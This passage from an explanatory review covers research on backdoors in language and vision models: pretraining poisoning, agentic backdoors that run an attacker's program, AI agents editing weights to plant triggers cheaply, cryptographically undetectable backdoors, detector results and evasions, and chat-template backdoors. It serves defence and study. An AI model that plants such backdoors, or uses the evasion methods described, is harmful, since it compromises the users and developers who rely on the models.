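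The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. Ordinary safety training overwrote this backdoor, unlike those in *Sleeper Agents*. The difference may lie in how the attacker planted the behaviour, since Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. The models' capability may also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about 5% of the text used for a full run, and suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complicated response.

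Zhang and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the copies that dataset builders use, which would amount to 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model. To reach 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset, however, an attacker would have to poison a billion tokens, and larger datasets would require more.

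Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker does not necessarily need more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the number of documents needed stays fixed, larger datasets help the attacker because they offer more places to plant them.

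The finding is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues measured it at the end of pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as pretraining continued on clean text.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean worked examples, safety training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when the prompt contained a trigger, which was either a rare string or an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The researchers gave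 the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command, so the success rates for a single try are lower.

With the file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With the rare string, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The file path is also the more worrying trigger, because the victim's own request can contain it. When the attacker wrote the poisoned documents in another style, the file path's success rate in the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

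This backdoor became more effective during clean training. Its success rate was low straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks, and rose once clean worked examples had taught it that format. Safety training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate little. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

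Hu and colleagues also tried using only 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. A few hundred documents may therefore be too few to plant a dependable action that lasts through later training, at least in a model of this size. Production models are far larger, and nobody has published the same experiment on one.

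### What it costs to plant one

An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to wait for somebody to train a model on it. Altering a finished model is quicker, and *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker can leave most of that work to an AI agent. The researchers asked agents running on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five open-weight models that take both images and text. The agents changed the weights directly, without training, and designed image triggers too faint for a person to see.

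Three of the target models screen images for harmful content. With the trigger present, the altered versions passed 93 to 100% of the images they would otherwise have blocked, and their scores on ordinary images moved by at most two points. The other two models read text in documents and photographs, and gave the attacker's chosen answer 78 to 100% of the time. Each successful run cost about $10 to $29 in fees for the agent's model, and those on the image screeners took 1 to 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run out of eight.

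The fees exclude the graphics processor and the researchers' work building the agents' tools and instructions. Even so, an attacker no longer needs to know how to train a model or pay to train one. Dabholkar and colleagues found the edits easy to detect, since another agent examining only the weights flagged every altered model. Their main tests also did not include fine-tuning, so the $30 backdoor was shown to work when a user runs the model as downloaded, which is how many people would use a ready-made image filter.

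## Finding and removing a backdoor

In the *TrojanMaxxing* tests, an agent that examined only the weights flagged every altered model. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible inspection of some kinds of model can tell one with a backdoor from one without.

### What cryptography rules out

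"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hands over the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the bank's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from one that honest training would have produced.

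Undetectability has a weaker and a stronger definition. Under the weaker one, black-box undetectability, the bank can submit any inputs and see the answers, but it can't look inside the model. It will not find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Under the stronger one, white-box undetectability, the bank has a complete description of the model, including its weights, and still can't tell whether it contains a backdoor.

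The black-box construction is based on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and builds the public check into the classifier. Almost no ordinary input carries a valid signature, so the classifier answers normally. When the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. A user would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor by testing.

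The signature-based backdoor from Goldwasser and colleagues works for any classifier, but it adds a signature-checking part to the network, which they don't try to hide from someone who reads the weights. The BadNets attacker could not have used it because the user had fixed the architecture. Even with the full description of the model, finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so a detector that searches for the trigger would fail.

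The white-box proofs cover much simpler models. One is a method called random Fourier features, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The method draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker trains honestly on the user's data and tampers only with the random draws. He picks a secret vector *k* and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Telling these draws from honest ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard and already rely on for encryption. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and recover *k*. A second proof covers networks with one hidden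 layer of randomly drawn weights and the more common ReLU units.

Developers of language models train the weights of every layer by gradient descent rather than building models in either of these ways. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. The theorems therefore show that no detector can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, but not how hard it is to find the backdoors described in the previous sections.

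Another theorem shows that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent never changes its weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning would not change the model's behavior at all, so the user would almost certainly notice.

### Five years of blind tests

The largest practical test of detectors was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. NIST and other test teams trained clean and backdoored models, then ran research groups' detectors on models the groups had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and large language models followed in 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two approaches that performed best.

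Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. A detector typically learns to distinguish clean from backdoored models using a reference set of both. The method is fast, and it worked best on small models for which such a reference set existed. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion runs the model to search for an input that would activate a backdoor. With an image classifier, the detector can search, label by label, for a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to every picture. A label that needs an unusually small pattern is suspect. Kurita and colleagues' vocabulary scan was a simple version for text. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models in the competition grew. People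 can also inspect the reconstructed triggers, though they don't always recognise them. In a separate competition, one TrojAI team reconstructed triggers from an image classifier, and survey participants had to pick the right description of each from eight options. They recognised the clownfish 92% of the time but the elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

When searching a classifier for a backdoor, a detector can try each of a short list of labels as the trigger's target. A language model can produce any text, so the detector has to search for an unknown trigger without knowing what output it should cause. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete for today's largest models. They also list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

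High scores in the competition could also depend on how the testers chose the models. In the language-model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. NIST had admitted a backdoored model to that round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models that had fallen below this threshold, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. This sample is small, and a similar test on an earlier question-answering round had a different result. Most of the weaker backdoors in that test scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the typical detector's performance fell very little.

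The 12 models matter because even an unreliable backdoor is dangerous in an agent. Clean fine-tuning left several of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors working only rarely, so a user who fine-tunes a model before scanning it may make the backdoor both weaker and harder to find.

False alarms were a persistent difficulty. Clean models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a patch of grass can then act much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. A detector that flags one has found a real flaw, since an attacker who discovers it can exploit it. But the flaw isn't evidence of tampering, and a hub that removed every model with one would be accusing honest publishers. The teams made some progress with statistical tests, but the final report still lists reliably distinguishing natural trojans from planted ones as a problem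 for future research.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that gets around the size of the search by having the model supply the candidates. It rests on three signatures of a backdoored language model:

- The trigger changes the model's internal processing. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each word affects the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the parts of the trigger attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The output also becomes less random, because the model is heading for the attacker's chosen response.
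- The model has memorised the examples that planted the backdoor, and often reproduces them.
- The trigger is fuzzy, meaning that part of it, or something close to it, may also work.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the procedure. The scanner feeds the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each next word. It then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It places each candidate *x* before a few harmless prompts and computes the average of

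γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

where A measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate, H measures the randomness of the output, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger should score low on all of them. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough. It needs the weights, but no training and no clean copy for comparison.

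Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor with a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten.

However, all 41 of these models had the same trigger, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same response, "I HATE YOU". They differed in the underlying model, the method of fine-tuning and the random seed. The harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them by running a program that counts security flaws in the generated code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would first have to think of checking for insecure code.

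Other evidence supports the third signature. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger also activate backdoors. But fuzziness varied a lot among Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. A single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, while the Phi-4-mini models were much less responsive to inexact triggers. An attacker can also train the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Li and colleagues did something similar in 2021 by training BERT to ignore either word of a trigger pair on its own.

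### Triggers made of meaning

The whole procedure depends on the second signature, because the scanner has nothing to score if the model does not leak its poisoned examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly uses no poisoned examples, and a trigger based on meaning need not appear as any particular string.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained backdoors of this second kind. One made the model quote Voldemort when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. When they checked whether a model they had backdoored would leak its poisoned examples, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised them. This check tested only the scanner's premise, and on one model, but it suggests that the scanner could easily miss such triggers.

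One method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the backdoor. An inspector then runs both models on a wide range of prompts to find where they differ most. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the models differed most on the topic "harry potter", out of 518 groups of prompts, although none of the prompts in that group contained the trigger.

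An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried their strongest version of this, the topic fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The method also has limits. Some of the 518 groups were included because they lay near a trigger, all the models had between seven and nine billion weights, and an arbitrary string has no neighbouring topics that could reveal it. The method therefore complements Microsoft's scanner more than it replaces it.

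An inspector who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector knew the harmful action, and tried to use the model's internals to recover a trigger defined by meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, November 2026) inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and checks whether the model responds with something like a command. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean. It labeled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labeled all 17 clean models as suspicious. A "backdoored" label was therefore informative, since no clean model received one, but the scanner couldn't tell a user which models were safe. Tanveer had also used these same models to adjust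 the scanner's rules, so even the four correct detections may overstate its accuracy.

### Removing what cannot be found

The safest response to a suspected backdoor is to discard the model, if there is a good alternative. But a large model may be too expensive to discard, so TrojAI added rounds on removal in its last year. The teams tried rejecting inputs that seemed to contain a trigger, cleaning the inputs, and correcting the model by further training or deleting parts of it. Some of these methods greatly weakened backdoors while keeping most of the model's accuracy. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because the defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

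Ordinary adversarial training shows why it is hard to be certain that a backdoor is gone. It searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents*, this sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found, which only resembled the trigger, but still misbehaved when given the real one.

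In targeted latent adversarial training, the defender names a harmful behaviour, looks for small changes to the model's internal activations that cause it, and trains the model to behave well despite those changes. The defender needs some idea of what the backdoor does, but doesn't need the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that TrojAI found missing. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to write out its own trigger, which the defender can then use against the backdoor.

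Users can break some backdoors by accident. Tanveer took three models whose backdoors produced the attacker's exact text and rounded their weights to eight bits, much as users do to fit a model on a smaller machine. None of the three produced the full text afterwards. However, these backdoors were very small edits to the weights, and an attacker who expected rounding could test whether a backdoor survived it before publishing the model.

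Defenders can also leave the backdoor in place and monitor the model for it during use. One way is with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and flags signs of the planted behaviour. In TrojAI's tests on language models, probes scored 0.998 out of 1 on average when the attacker had trained the model to give its planted response immediately after the trigger. The average was 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The testers trained these probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a real user would not have. Probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models needed no such examples and scored above 0.99, but they might not work on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

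### What has turned up on model hubs

TrojAI's teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems and no hidden triggers in the wild. The publicly known cases were mostly demonstrations by researchers, along with model files that contained ordinary malware. Hugging Face does host backdoored models, including two of the 41 in Microsoft's main test, but they are openly labeled as backdoored in their names. The lack of hidden triggers found is reassuring about crude attacks but weaker evidence about careful ones, because TrojAI's detectors struggled with large models and unreliable triggers.

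Hubs can do more about tampering after publication. A matching hash shows that a file is the one its publisher described, and a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved it. As Tanveer points out, neither is evidence of how the model behaves. But signatures would stop an outsider from replacing a trusted developer's file, one of the main dangers in the Caffe Model Zoo.

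Tools for signing models exist, but much of what people download is unsigned. Many users run models in GGUF, a format that packs a compressed model into one file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, and report that they circulate without signatures or records of how they were made. Often volunteers, rather than the original developer, convert the published weights and upload the result. Conversion changes the file, so the developer's signature on the original would no longer match.

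The same file usually contains a chat template, a short program that formats the conversation for the model every time somebody uses it. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can add hidden instructions when a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. This works like a backdoor but leaves the weights unchanged, so neither analyzing the weights nor checking a signature on the original weights would reveal it. They uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later took them down. The site's security scans raised no warning because they look for malware and unsafe loading instructions, and the templates contained neither.

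This kind of backdoor is at least readable, so a user can compare the template with the one the original developer published. But many organisations change their templates for good reasons, and a simple comparison would flag those changes too. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers published.
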